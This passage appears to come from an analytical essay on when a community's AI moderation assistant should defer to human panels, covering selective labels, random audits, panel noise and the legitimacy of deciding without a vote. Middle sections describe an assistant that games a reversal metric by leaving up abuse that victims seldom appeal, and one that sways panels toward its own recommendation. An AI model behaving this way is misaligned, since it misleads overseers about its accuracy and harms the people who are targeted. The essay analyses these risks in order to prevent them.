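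Kahan and colleagues accept that the Court might have defended the same result in other ways. It could have adopted a uniform rule so that police would know what they were allowed to do. It could have argued that judges understand better than jurors how damages would affect policing. Or it could have left car chases to elected officials, because chases endanger voters in general, not only suspects.

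### Whose question was it?

In *"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe," And Whose Version of the Fourth Amendment?*, Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked on the case for Scott, objects that the survey asked the wrong questions. Kahan had also supported Scott's side, as a lawyer for a group of local governments. According to Kerr, the Court's rule was that police may end a dangerous chase that threatens bystanders' lives. Only the danger mattered under this rule, and large majorities agreed that Harris was dangerous.

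The published figures partly support Kerr. Even among people like Linda, 67% would say that Harris put the public at great risk of death, and the groups divided much more over fault and the decision to chase. But a third would disagree, which is a lot if no reasonable jury could reject the claim. Some of those who disagree may still think that Harris threatened lives, since "great risk of death" is a stronger phrase than the one in the Court's rule.

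Kahan and colleagues answered that the Court had justified its rule by saying there was only one reasonable way to weigh the risks. Because the survey showed that people weigh them differently, Kahan and colleagues questioned whether the Court should have adopted a rule that kept the matter from juries. In *More on Scott v. Harris*, Kerr replied that judges, not the public, set the constitutional limits on police force. Juries rarely rule on these disputes, because most arise when judges decide whether to exclude evidence from a criminal trial. When someone sues an officer, a separate legal protection usually ends the case before trial unless the officer clearly broke established law.

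Marquette Law School's *What Do Reasonable Jurors Get to Decide After Scott v. Harris?* (2008) makes a different criticism of the decision. The majority mentioned a reasonable jury only when discussing how dangerous Harris was, and treated the remaining questions, including whether the force was reasonable, as questions of law for judges. Even jurors whom the Court considered reasonable therefore had no say on those questions.

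A community can keep a case from its panel in two ways. It can predict that its members would all agree, which a survey could disprove. Or it can decide that the question belongs to the moderators, in which case the members' opinions don't show whether the decision was right. An AI assistant should be free to make the prediction, but the community should decide which questions belong to the panel.

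The critics also disagree about what divides people. Sherry (2011), responding to a later article by Kahan, argues that people disagree about Supreme Court decisions because of their values, not because they see the facts differently. The chase survey partly fits this, since the groups divided most over fault and whether the chase was worthwhile. But values may also change what people see. In *They Saw a Protest*, participants all watched the same video of a demonstration, which half believed was outside an abortion clinic and half believed was outside a military recruitment office. People with the same outlook gave different accounts of whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened others, depending on which protest they thought they were watching. A moderator who showed everyone the same evidence to settle a dispute might therefore leave them just as divided.

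### Waiting for an objection

A community can propose a decision and see whether anyone objects, instead of trying to predict disagreement. Wikipedia does this for articles that seem obviously unsuitable. Any editor can propose an article for deletion by adding a notice to it. If nobody objects within seven days, an administrator can delete it. Anyone, including the article's author, can stop the process by removing the notice, and nobody may then propose the article for deletion this way again.

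Editors who still want to delete the article have to start a discussion, which normally lasts a week. Someone then decides what the consensus is, mainly by judging the arguments rather than counting votes. Wikipedia's snowball clause lets an editor end a discussion early if one side has no realistic chance of winning. The editor is predicting the outcome, and a reasonable objection afterwards serves as a check because it suggests that the discussion should have continued.

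The US Senate handles much of its routine business in a similar way. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects to a proposal, and if nobody does, the Senate adopts it without a vote. One objection sends the matter back to the ordinary procedure, with debate and voting.

A single objection can reveal something that no forecast would catch, such as a slang word that only some members recognise as an insult. But how often objections occur depends heavily on how many people are watching. If each of n people independently has a chance a of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is

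1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of members would object to a decision. The chance that someone objects is about 5% if 5 people see it, but 87% if 200 do. An obscure Wikipedia article can therefore be deleted without an objection, while an equally weak article on a popular subject goes to a full discussion. Requiring more than one objection would reduce the number of discussions about popular articles, but it would protect obscure ones even less.

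People can also object for reasons unrelated to the decision. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville used objections to hold up more than 400 military promotions for months to protest a Defense Department policy on travel for abortions. The Senate could have voted on the officers one at a time, but that would have taken far too long. An objection gives someone this much leverage only if the full procedure takes a lot of time or effort. A community could discourage such tactics by requiring a relevant reason for each objection or limiting each person's number of objections, though both measures would also stop some sincere objections.

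### Counting reversals instead of mistakes

Because nobody can measure the assistant's error rate, a community might be tempted to count reversals instead. If authors could appeal the assistant's decisions to a panel, the community could record how often panels reversed them and train the assistant to minimize that number. Unlike a doctor's error rate, the number of reversals can be measured without knowing the true label for each case.

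A high reversal rate among appeals doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong. The Supreme Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews, but it chooses those cases from thousands. In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube relied more on automated moderation because of the pandemic and removed about 11.4 million videos. Users appealed about 3% of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos, or about 1.4% of all the videos it had removed. Those figures don't show how many of the other removals were mistakes.

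Suppose the assistant removes 1,000 posts and panels would have kept 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. Authors appeal 30 of the wrong removals and 45 of the right ones. Panels reverse 30 of the 75 decisions, a reversal rate of 40%. The community then makes appealing easier, and authors appeal 60 of the wrong removals and 270 of the right ones. The reversal rate falls to 18% and the share of all removals that panels reverse doubles from 3% to 6%, even though the assistant's error rate hasn't changed.

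A drop in the reversal rate could therefore mean that the assistant has improved, that more people are making hopeless appeals, or that people with good cases have given up. In courts, the rate also excludes some decisions that the higher court would have made differently, because higher courts often defer to the lower court's judgement.

Training an assistant to minimise reversals would do more damage than misreporting its error. Suppose authors appeal 30% of wrongful removals, but the people a post demeans challenge only 2% of the posts the assistant wrongly leaves up. They may not know about the post, or they may fear attracting more abuse. Let p be the chance that a panel would remove a post. Removing it leads to a reversal with probability 0.30(1 − p), and leaving it up leads to one with probability 0.02p. The assistant minimises reversals by removing the post only if

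0.02p > 0.30(1 − p), or p > 0.94

An assistant that tried to minimize reversals on appeal would leave up a post that 90% of panels would remove, because the people who would win an appeal almost never file one. If the assistant also learned which authors rarely appeal, it could reduce reversals further by removing their posts more readily. In both cases, reversals would fall while the assistant disagreed with the panel more often.

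If people appeal some kinds of mistake less often than others, the community could correct for the difference by giving more weight to appeals against the mistakes people seldom appeal. To do that, it would need to know how likely people are to appeal each kind of mistake, and it would have to learn this by reaching verdicts on some cases that nobody appealed.

Some mistakes also do lasting harm before anyone reverses them. Wikipedia's administrators can restore a deleted article, but a lawsuit lost because of a wrong forecast is harder to undo. In a 2019 case, federal appeals judge Costa considered whether someone who had lost in federal court could reopen the case after the court's forecast of state law proved wrong years later. Federal courts rarely reopen a final judgment just because a later ruling has changed the law.

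How much harm a mistake does before its reversal should affect whether the community waits for an appeal. Take the same 1,000 removals, with 100 mistakes and a loss of 0.05 for each panel. Sending every post to a panel before removing it has a total loss of 50. Suppose instead that the assistant removes the posts at once, and authors appeal 90 of the 100 wrong removals and 45 of the right ones. The 10 mistakes that nobody appeals add a loss of 10, and the 135 panels add 6.75. If a share h of the harm happens before a panel restores a post, the 90 reversed mistakes add 90h. The total is

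16.75 + 90h

Waiting for appeals is better when h is below about 0.37. Restoring a recipe a week later undoes most of the harm, so the assistant can remove it and wait for an appeal. For a post announcing a meeting that evening, h is close to 1, so the assistant should convene a panel before removing it, if one can meet in time. The comparison also depends on people appealing. If authors appealed only 30 of the 100 wrong removals, the loss would be about 74 even with no lasting harm, and sending every post to a panel would be better.

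## How can a deferral rule be checked if only deferred cases get a verdict?

An AI that defers only the cases it is unsure about gets no verdicts on the rest. If the community's assistant leaves up a post because it is confident a panel would do the same, no panel reviews it, and nobody finds out whether the assistant was right. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests.

### Verdicts on the wrong posts

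Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, so the defendants whose outcomes it knows are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known a related problem as verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, the results can misstate how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

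Suppose the community handles its 1,000 yearly reports as before, so that the assistant decides 700 clear posts and panels decide the other 300. The assistant records a forecast for every post, and the panels contradict it on 56 of their 300, or 19%, which is what it expected. Those 300 verdicts are compatible with very different results on the 700 posts that no panel saw:

- The assistant may be wrong about 7 of them, as it believes. The year's loss is then 22, including 15 for the panels.
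- It may have mistaken a new insult for a harmless nickname and be wrong about 49. The loss is then 64, which is more than the 50 the community would have incurred by sending every post to a panel.

The 19% is a poor guide to the error rate on the confident posts, which is 1% in one case and 7% in the other. Even if calibration on the deferred posts were perfect, the community could not tell from that which rate applies.

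Retraining on the available verdicts can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be read as describing a lender whose applicants would all repay. The model scores nine-tenths of them slightly too low for a loan, so the lender lends only to the other tenth, who repay. A single parameter controls both groups' scores, and retraining on these loans pushes the accepted group's scores as high as they can go and everyone else's as low as they can go. Retraining on data from all the applicants would have given both groups equal scores.

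Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are under-represented in it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the data include everything the decision-makers saw. With a fixed confidence threshold, for example, posts above the threshold have no chance of reaching a panel, so there are no verdicts on them to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing labels where human experts consistently make the same decision, but this requires humans to have looked at similar cases.

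Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would jail, which reveals what happens when those people are released. A single assistant with one threshold doesn't provide this variation.

The community can get its missing verdicts more easily than the court can get its missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that come into being only when someone accepts a case. A constitutive verdict is the second kind, because it doesn't exist until a panel sits. But the community can create one whenever it likes by paying for a panel, whereas the court would have to release people it considered likely to abscond.

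### Tasting apples that look bad

Computer scientists call a similar problem "apple tasting". Someone inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but only tasting reveals whether an apple is good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares this to spam filtering, because people often don't check the messages a filter has caught.

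A taster who discards every apple that looks bad could repeat the same mistake forever. Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2000, found a way to adapt learning methods that expect to see every answer. If such a method would wrongly taste at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋, the adapted version makes an expected number of mistakes over T apples of at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

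The square root comes from a trade-off between wasted tastings and mistakes. Suppose the taster tastes each bad-looking apple with probability p. This wastes at most pT tastings on average. Each misconception lasts until a random tasting exposes it, which takes about 1/p apples, so the misconceptions cause about M₋/p mistakes. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋).

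For the assistant, neither removing a post nor leaving it up reveals the verdict, but an unnecessary panel adds a loss of only c, compared with 1 for a mistake. With M misconceptions, the same trade-off gives an audit probability of √(M/(cT)) and a loss of about 2√(cTM). Over ten years the assistant would decide 7,000 posts confidently. With c at 0.05 and a single misconception, it should send about 5% of them to panels, for a loss of about 37. Sending all 7,000 would bring a loss of 350. The real loss would be somewhat higher if panels take time to meet, since the assistant would keep making the mistake while it waits. The model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay.

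Choosing the order of cases can help. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company that picks which applicants to interview next, partly to learn which features of an application matter. They show that for some problems, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But this result holds only if some rule in a known set fits every label. When verdicts are noisy, no rule does, and the guarantee goes back to roughly the square root of the number of cases.

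In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) apply the idea to social platforms. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, so its reviewers could see only a tiny share. A common approach sends a post to a reviewer if the review might improve the decision on that post. Lykouris and Weng show that this is inefficient, because the reviewer's label also improves later decisions. Their algorithm therefore reserves one place in the review queue for posts of a type that has too few labels to tell whether removal is right.

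This works for gaps that show up in the assistant's statistics. If the assistant classifies the new insult as a harmless nickname, a type that already has many labels, the algorithm is unlikely to send it to a reviewer.

### Random audits

To find mistakes that the assistant has no reason to suspect, the community can send a random share of confident posts to panels:

1. Set the audit probability for each kind of post in advance. It can be higher for some kinds than for others, but never zero.
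2. Record the assistant's decision on a post, then draw a random number to determine whether a panel sits.
3. Let the panel decide the post, and note whether its verdict differs from the recorded decision.
4. Weight each difference by the inverse of the post's audit probability.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of confident posts.

Suppose the assistant is very confident about 600 posts and fairly confident about 100. The community audits 5% of the 600 and 20% of the 100, which takes 50 panels. The panels contradict the assistant on one post from the first group and two from the second. Each audited post represents 20 posts in the first group and 5 in the second, so the estimate is 30 mistakes in 700 posts, or 4.3%. Without this weighting it would be 3 out of 50, or 6%, because the audits over-represent the posts the assistant was less confident about.

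A forecast of the assistant's errors can make the estimate less variable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this approach whenever there is a budget for human audits. In the standard form of the estimate, each post contributes

f + (R / φ) · (d − f)

where f is the forecast chance of a contradiction, φ is the audit probability, R is 1 if a panel sat and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the panel contradicted the assistant and 0 if it agreed. If f is 1% for every post but the true rate is 7%, the average contribution is 0.01 + (0.07 − 0.01), or 7%. A bad forecast makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the forecast for a post comes from a model fitted without that post's audit.

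Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use audits to adjust the confidence threshold as cases arrive. An expert reviews every decision below the threshold and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. The user chooses α, the share of the AI's mistakes that may escape review. Each time a review finds a mistake, the threshold changes by

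η · (1 − π − α) / π

where π was the chance of reviewing that case and η is a step size. With η at 0.01, α at 10% and γ at 5%, a mistake found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17. A mistake in a case below the threshold lowers it by only 0.001. A single confident mistake can therefore send many more cases to the expert.

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert always corrects a mistake, which holds by definition for a panel whose verdict is the standard. Their guarantee holds regardless of how cases arrive, but it allows the share of mistakes that escape to differ from α by as much as (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of mistakes. With the settings above, this is 120/n. If the community's assistant makes 63 mistakes a year, counting its forecasts on deferred posts, the community would need about 19 years of cases to guarantee a gap of no more than 10 percentage points.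 The guarantee is much more useful to a large platform.

### No contradictions in 300 audits

Suppose the community audits 300 randomly chosen confident posts and no panel contradicts the assistant. If the true rate of contradiction were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The community can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When audits find no contradictions, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. One contradiction in 300 audits would raise it to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

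Much smaller samples can reveal a serious problem. If the assistant is wrong about 7% of its confident posts, 59 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If none of the 59 audits contradicted the assistant, that would be enough to bound its error rate at 5%, the convening cost in the example.

The 300 panels cost 15 in total to convene, but they also correct any mistakes they find. If the assistant is wrong on 1% of the posts, the audits prevent about 3 mistakes, for a net cost of 12. Time may be the greater difficulty, because a community that audits a tenth of its 700 confident posts each year needs more than four years to reach 300. An update to the assistant in that time could make the earlier audits out of date.

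The 1% is also an average. If the new insult appears in 0.5% of confident posts and the assistant gets every one of them wrong, 300 audits still have a 22% chance of including none of those posts. The community could audit posts about smaller groups more often and weight the results accordingly. But it would need about 3,000 audits to bound the error at 1% for each of ten groups.

### Separating mistakes from noise

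Even an ideal assistant would rarely pass this test, because different panels can reach different verdicts on the same post. Suppose that on every confident post, 4% of panels would disagree with the most common verdict. An assistant that always chose the most common verdict would still be contradicted in about 12 of 300 audits, on average.

The community can measure this noise by giving some posts two independent panels, as NeurIPS did with papers. Suppose it does so for 500 posts the assistant was confident about. Each panel contradicts the assistant on 30 posts, and the panels disagree with each other on 38. On each of those 38 posts, exactly one panel contradicted the assistant, which accounts for 38 of the 60 contradictions. The other 22 come from 11 posts on which both panels contradicted it.

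The measured divergence is 6%, but both panels rejected the assistant's decision on only 11 posts (2.2%). Some of those 11 rejections may also be due to chance. If a post divides possible panels evenly, two panels will both go against the assistant a quarter of the time. Putting the 11 posts to more panels would help show which ones the assistant had misjudged.

The community needs both figures. The full 6% belongs in the deferral loss because the actual verdict is the standard. That is above the convening cost of 0.05, so these posts should on average go to panels. The 2.2% is a better guide to whether more training would help, because training can't teach the AI to predict which way a particular panel will happen to go.

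### Learning from fewer expert decisions

Recent deferral methods need fewer expert decisions but rely on labels that a panel can't supply in advance. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) describes how to train a system when each expert has annotated only some of the cases. The method alternates between inferring the missing annotations and using them to update its models of the experts and the AI.

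They tested it on a set of everyday images with two simulated experts, each reliable on half of the categories and wrong half the time on the rest. Accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and the experts, was 75.4% with every annotation available and 71.2% with 70% of them missing, compared with 67.7% for a simple method that ignored missing experts. On a set of tissue images with two real experts, removing 70% of the annotations reduced the average only from 89.5% to 88.4%.

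Every case in these tests still had a true label, which helps in inferring what a missing expert would probably have said. When a panel's verdict is the standard, the verdict is both the annotation and the true label, so a case without a verdict has neither. Nguyen and colleagues also removed annotations at random, whereas the assistant's missing verdicts are concentrated among the posts it was confident about.

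*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* saves queries by choosing which expert to ask during training. For each case, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It then queries that expert with a probability that depends on how much the deferral rules still under consideration disagree, and weights the answer by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. In tests on ten datasets, this matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% as many queries. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one category and guessed on the others.

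The analysis also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. A panel that sets the standard meets this condition by definition, but the method also requires a known label for every training case, which the community doesn't have. The community could still borrow the sampling idea by training several verdict forecasters and auditing posts more often where they disagree. It would need a minimum audit rate for posts where they agree, since forecasters trained on the same verdicts can make the same mistake.

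Other methods learn from the outcomes of the AI's own decisions. Dang and colleagues' learner sometimes takes a random action, then observes whether it was correct. The assistant finds out whether its own decision was correct only if a panel rules on the post, so making random decisions about posts would harm people without teaching it anything.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers experts with predictable errors, such as a weather model that always forecasts too high. The system consults the expert and then corrects the answer, and it learns the true outcome every time, whether or not it consulted the expert. Correcting a panel's verdict this way would overrule the standard. The method also assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't change the weather. But a panel's verdict creates the outcome and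 may become a precedent for later panels. Members also learn from one another and from earlier cases, so a model fitted to last year's panels may not describe this year's.

### When the assistant moves the standard

If panel members see the assistant's recommendation before they vote, their agreement with it partly reflects its influence on them. Suppose 40% of members would vote to remove a post. A panel of eleven that votes without seeing a recommendation would remove it about 25% of the time. If the assistant recommends removal and a quarter of the members who would have kept the post change their minds, the share in favour of removal rises to 55%, and the panel removes the post 63% of the time. The assistant's measured error falls from 75% to 37%, even though its forecast has not improved.

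The assistant gains whichever way it recommends. If it had correctly expected the panel to keep the post, and a quarter of the members who favoured removal had followed its recommendation, its error would have fallen from 25% to 8%.

A community can measure this effect by hiding the recommendation from a random half of its panels. Suppose each half has 150 panels, and the assistant agrees with 81% of the panels that didn't see its recommendation and 90% of those that did. The gap of 9 percentage points is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

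Precedent can have a similar effect even if no panel sees the assistant's recommendation. Members may decide what the rule allows by looking at what is already on the site. If the assistant has left up hundreds of similar jokes, those members are relying partly on its own decisions.

The wider community can also get used to the assistant's decisions. Suppose 60% of members would remove a certain kind of joke, but the assistant always leaves it up. A panel of eleven would contradict the assistant 75% of the time. If a tenth of those who object stop objecting each year, 39% still object after four years, and a panel would contradict the assistant about 23% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would see a large improvement, although the assistant's decisions had not changed.

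Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a result that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to each change. A stable model is the best one for the population it has produced, but a different model might do better on the population it would have produced. If members react strongly, there may be more than one stable result. An assistant could make a community tolerant by always leaving up the joke, or strict by always removing it, and in either case it would then predict its panels' verdicts accurately.

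To find out whether the standard has moved, the community can send old posts to new panels. Suppose it resends 200 posts and 60 verdicts change, 45 from removal to keeping and 15 from keeping to removal. Noise alone would make both kinds of change equally likely, and would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 times. The result would show that the standard had shifted, but not that the assistant had caused it. Members may have changed their minds after a debate, or new people may have joined.

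### Hiding the recommendation

The simplest protection is to have panel members vote without knowing what the assistant decided. If a post has already disappeared from the site, members can guess the decision, so an audited post has to stay as it was until the panel votes. If panels sat only on posts the assistant was unsure about, members would have reason to think that every case they saw was close. Mixing in random audits, without telling the panel which posts are audits, weakens that inference.

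Blind convening takes time, and the delay matters most for urgent posts. It may also deprive panel members of useful help, such as an assistant finding the conversation around a post or earlier verdicts on similar ones. The assistant could supply that material without a recommendation, but its choice of material could still steer the panel. If working without the assistant's help raised the loss per convening from 0.05 to 0.07, blind convening for all 300 deferred posts would add 6 to the yearly loss. Doing it for a random third would add 2 and still provide 100 verdicts a year that no recommendation had influenced.

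Even then, members bring to the panel whatever they have absorbed from years of the assistant's decisions. Hiding a recommendation removes its direct influence on the vote, but it can't show what verdict the community would have reached if the assistant had never been there.

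## If the AI can predict the verdict, is anything lost by not asking?

Suppose that in years of audits, panels never disagree with the online community's assistant, even when they vote without seeing its recommendation. Suppose also that every properly chosen panel would return the same verdict on a given post, so verdict noise can't cause a wrong prediction. The assistant's verdict-prediction error is then zero, and under the deferral rule it should never convene another panel, however easy panels are to run. The community would get the same decisions its panels would have made, but no member would sit on a panel again.

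### What a panel would have done

Rawls gives a reason to object to replacing the procedure with a prediction. He points out that a division of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it. The same reasoning applies to any procedure whose result can't be checked against an outside standard, so people must actually carry the procedure out.

This argument doesn't quite apply to a perfect forecast. The assistant knows what a panel would decide, which is much more than knowing what one could decide, and there is only one decision a panel would make on each post. Anyone who still objects to not asking the panel needs a further reason.

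Dan and Eve are thinking of betting $50 on a coin toss, and a machine knows that they would make the bet and that Dan would lose. If the machine moves $50 from Dan's account to Eve's before they have agreed to anything, it has taken Dan's money, even though he would have ended the day with the same balance. The forecast can identify who would pay, but only the bet would have given Eve a right to the money.

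When a panel votes, it picks an outcome and exercises the authority that the community gave it. The deferral loss covers only the outcome. When the assistant decides on a post itself, the loss compares its decision with a verdict that no panel gave. That is harmless if the verdict would only have been evidence, as with the flood photograph. If the verdict is constitutive, a better forecast brings the assistant's decision closer to what the panel would have decided, but the panel still hasn't made a decision.

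Peter quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks procedures get their authority from people's need for some way to act together, not from the quality of the results. On her view, people must therefore "stand by their actual results". Peter also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argues that people rely partly on public discussion even to work out what they need. If an assistant forecast the outcome of such a discussion and the members never held it, they would lose that way of working out their needs.

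Peter's opponents include Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, who value an equal say only as a means to good outcomes. On their view, a perfect forecast is welcome because it saves people the work of voting. Sending all 1,000 of the year's reports to panels would take 11,000 votes, and many members would happily give up their share. Arneson and Wall might add that Dan's case is different because the $50 was his, whereas nobody owns a seat on a panel and most members don't sit on any given panel.

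That is a good answer to a member who complains about missing a turn, but it doesn't explain how the assistant came to have the panel's authority. Nobody has asked the members whether they want to hand over the work, though they may be glad to.

### Does a say matter if it changes nothing?

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment on whether people value being heard apart from any effect on the result. An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. An assistant that decides first and then listens might therefore keep part of the benefit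 of a hearing.

Later experiments suggest that the result matters more than the procedure. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 experiments in Sweden. In some, people read that a referendum, local politicians or expert officials had decided whether their municipality would ban religious symbols in schools. In others, school classes received about $290 on average and either gave it to Doctors Without Borders or spent it on a party. Getting the preferred outcome increased people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as a better procedure did. In 25 of the 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome also made people think the procedure was fairer. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people likewise found a decision much more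 acceptable if it went their way.

These results don't show that nothing is lost when a perfect forecast replaces the procedure. A member who wants a post to stay up will lose whether a panel or the assistant removes it, so the only difference is the effect of the procedure. In the Swedish experiments, a direct vote often increased acceptance, perhaps half as much as getting one's way did. But it mattered little whether experts or politicians decided, and in a further survey of 1,001 adults about a local ban on begging, a referendum made no detectable difference to acceptance.

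The study closest to the community's panel found no advantage in perceived legitimacy for a jury of users over an algorithm. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), Facebook users in the United States saw a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen decision, and were told that the decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. On a 20-point scale of legitimacy, the jury scored 0.13 points higher than the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.62, so the true difference could easily be a point in either direction. Experts scored nearly two points higher than both. Scores were about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed with a decision than when they strongly disagreed.

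About 30% of the participants worried that jurors would impose their own views. But they were judging strangers on a vast platform, and they hadn't set up the jury or expected to serve on it. A community that created its own panel might trust it more. Many of those who trusted the algorithm most attached conditions, such as fair design, checks on its decisions or an appeal to a person.

Taking part may also matter less than seeing that the process is fair. *Fair Process Matters* reports experiments in six countries on drafting a constitution. Participation by itself had little effect on people's support for the constitution, but signs of a fair process increased it. Even a fair process may not help the people a decision hurts most. *When Do Fair Procedures Not Matter* (2009) reports two studies, with 108 and 277 people, in which fair procedures didn't make a decision seem fairer to people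 if it violated something central to their identity. These people tended to doubt that anyone had considered their opinions. If a panel votes to leave up a post that insults a member's religion, that member may not see the decision as any fairer because there was a vote.

### Trust in a vote that was never counted

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they had opposed. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. The researchers recruited 181 online workers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen independently of the first group, saw a chart of other participants' predicted support for each proposal and could listen to recordings of those participants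 explaining their experiences. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

The chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also increased willingness to comply by 0.34, though that result was less certain. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but had little effect on most other measures. Among people who had done the interview, the chart increased trust much less, by about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people may have felt more invested in the process and more resentful about losing.

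The comparison group's process was especially bare, as people voted and then saw only the result and a brief justification. The experiment also can't separate the effect of hearing other people's voices from the effect of seeing how support was spread. Still, it suggests that an assistant could preserve some of what a panel offers by showing members the reasons on each side.

The study also shows why acceptance is a poor test of whether anything has been lost. The researchers fixed each result in advance and chose which profiles to display so that the predicted support matched it. People's votes had no effect on the decision, yet the chart made them trust it more. A platform could use the same method to win trust without giving its members a say. Rawls's objection is about whether people had a say, so evidence that they trust the decision doesn't answer it.

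Caputo's argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is closer to his. Caputo thinks AI could greatly improve decisions that apply fairly settled criteria to many cases, such as benefit claims. Technical rules, such as air-quality standards, are harder, but AI could make the reasoning behind them easier to check. Caputo draws the line at choices between competing values, such as how to balance a drug's safety against patients' access to it. Those choices need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. Letting an AI make them could amount to "values laundering", or presenting a moral choice as neutral.

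An assistant that acts on its forecast of a panel's verdict can partly defend its decision, because it is applying the members' values and not its own. But Caputo also wants people to be able to identify who is responsible for a decision. If the assistant removes a post because it predicts that a panel would, it acts without a decision from the eleven people who would have taken responsibility for the removal and could have given their reasons.

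### A price for deciding alone

The simplest way to include all this in the deferral rule is to extend the charge for deciding contested posts without a vote to every post. Let g be the loss from deciding a post without a panel, apart from any chance of a wrong decision. Then:

defer when verdict-prediction error + g > c

The community's ordinary assistant has an error rate of 1% on 700 clear posts a year, 8% on 200 doubtful ones and 40% on 100 hard ones. Convening a panel counts as a loss of 0.05. The table shows how many panels the rule would require each year with that assistant and with a perfect one.

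| Loss from deciding alone (g) | Panels, ordinary assistant | Panels, perfect assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If g is the same for every post, a value of 0.03 changes no decisions, and 0.06 sends every post to a panel, including obvious spam. The community would do better to set g by type of post. Suppose it chooses 0.06 for posts about members' religion or ethnicity and 0.01 for everything else. If 150 of the 1,000 reports are of the first type, and 100 of those are clear, the ordinary assistant convenes 400 panels and one that forecasts perfectly convenes 150, because perfect forecasting removes only the panels whose sole purpose was to prevent mistakes.

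Adding g may count the same benefit twice. The community arrived at 0.05 by asking members how many panels they would accept to prevent one wrong decision. Members who enjoy serving, or think it valuable in itself, may have given a higher number for that reason, which would already have lowered the 0.05 before g was added.

Convenience can also outweigh a fixed penalty for skipping a panel. If the loss from convening a panel rose from 0.05 to 0.07, it would exceed the 0.06 penalty for skipping one, and the perfect assistant would stop convening panels altogether. That is sensible if a hearing is one benefit among others, but not if members have a right to one. The formula also applies the same penalty to each skipped panel, whether the assistant skips one or all of them, even though a community that skips all of them may soon have nobody who knows how to run one.

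### Cases that must go to a panel

The community could instead list the cases that always need a panel, whatever the assistant predicts, such as permanent bans, complaints about the assistant itself and any post whose removal would set a new rule. A list meant to meet Rawls's objection can't make an exception for obvious answers, as the EU's duty to refer questions of law does, because an assistant that predicted perfectly would find every answer obvious.

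Suppose the community permanently bans 40 people a year, and the assistant's error rate on those cases is 1%. Forty panels add a loss of 2 and prevent an expected loss of 0.4. If preventing errors is the only benefit, the list adds a net loss of 1.6 a year. The community might still want the list, because it lets a person facing a permanent ban insist on a panel without having to show that the assistant might be wrong.

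With a list, that person knows in advance that a panel will sit, and anyone can check afterwards whether it did. To check whether the assistant had applied a price correctly, they would need its forecast, the convening cost and the value of g for that type of post. With a price, better forecasts or busier members could also reduce the number of posts that go to a panel without anybody deciding to reduce it.

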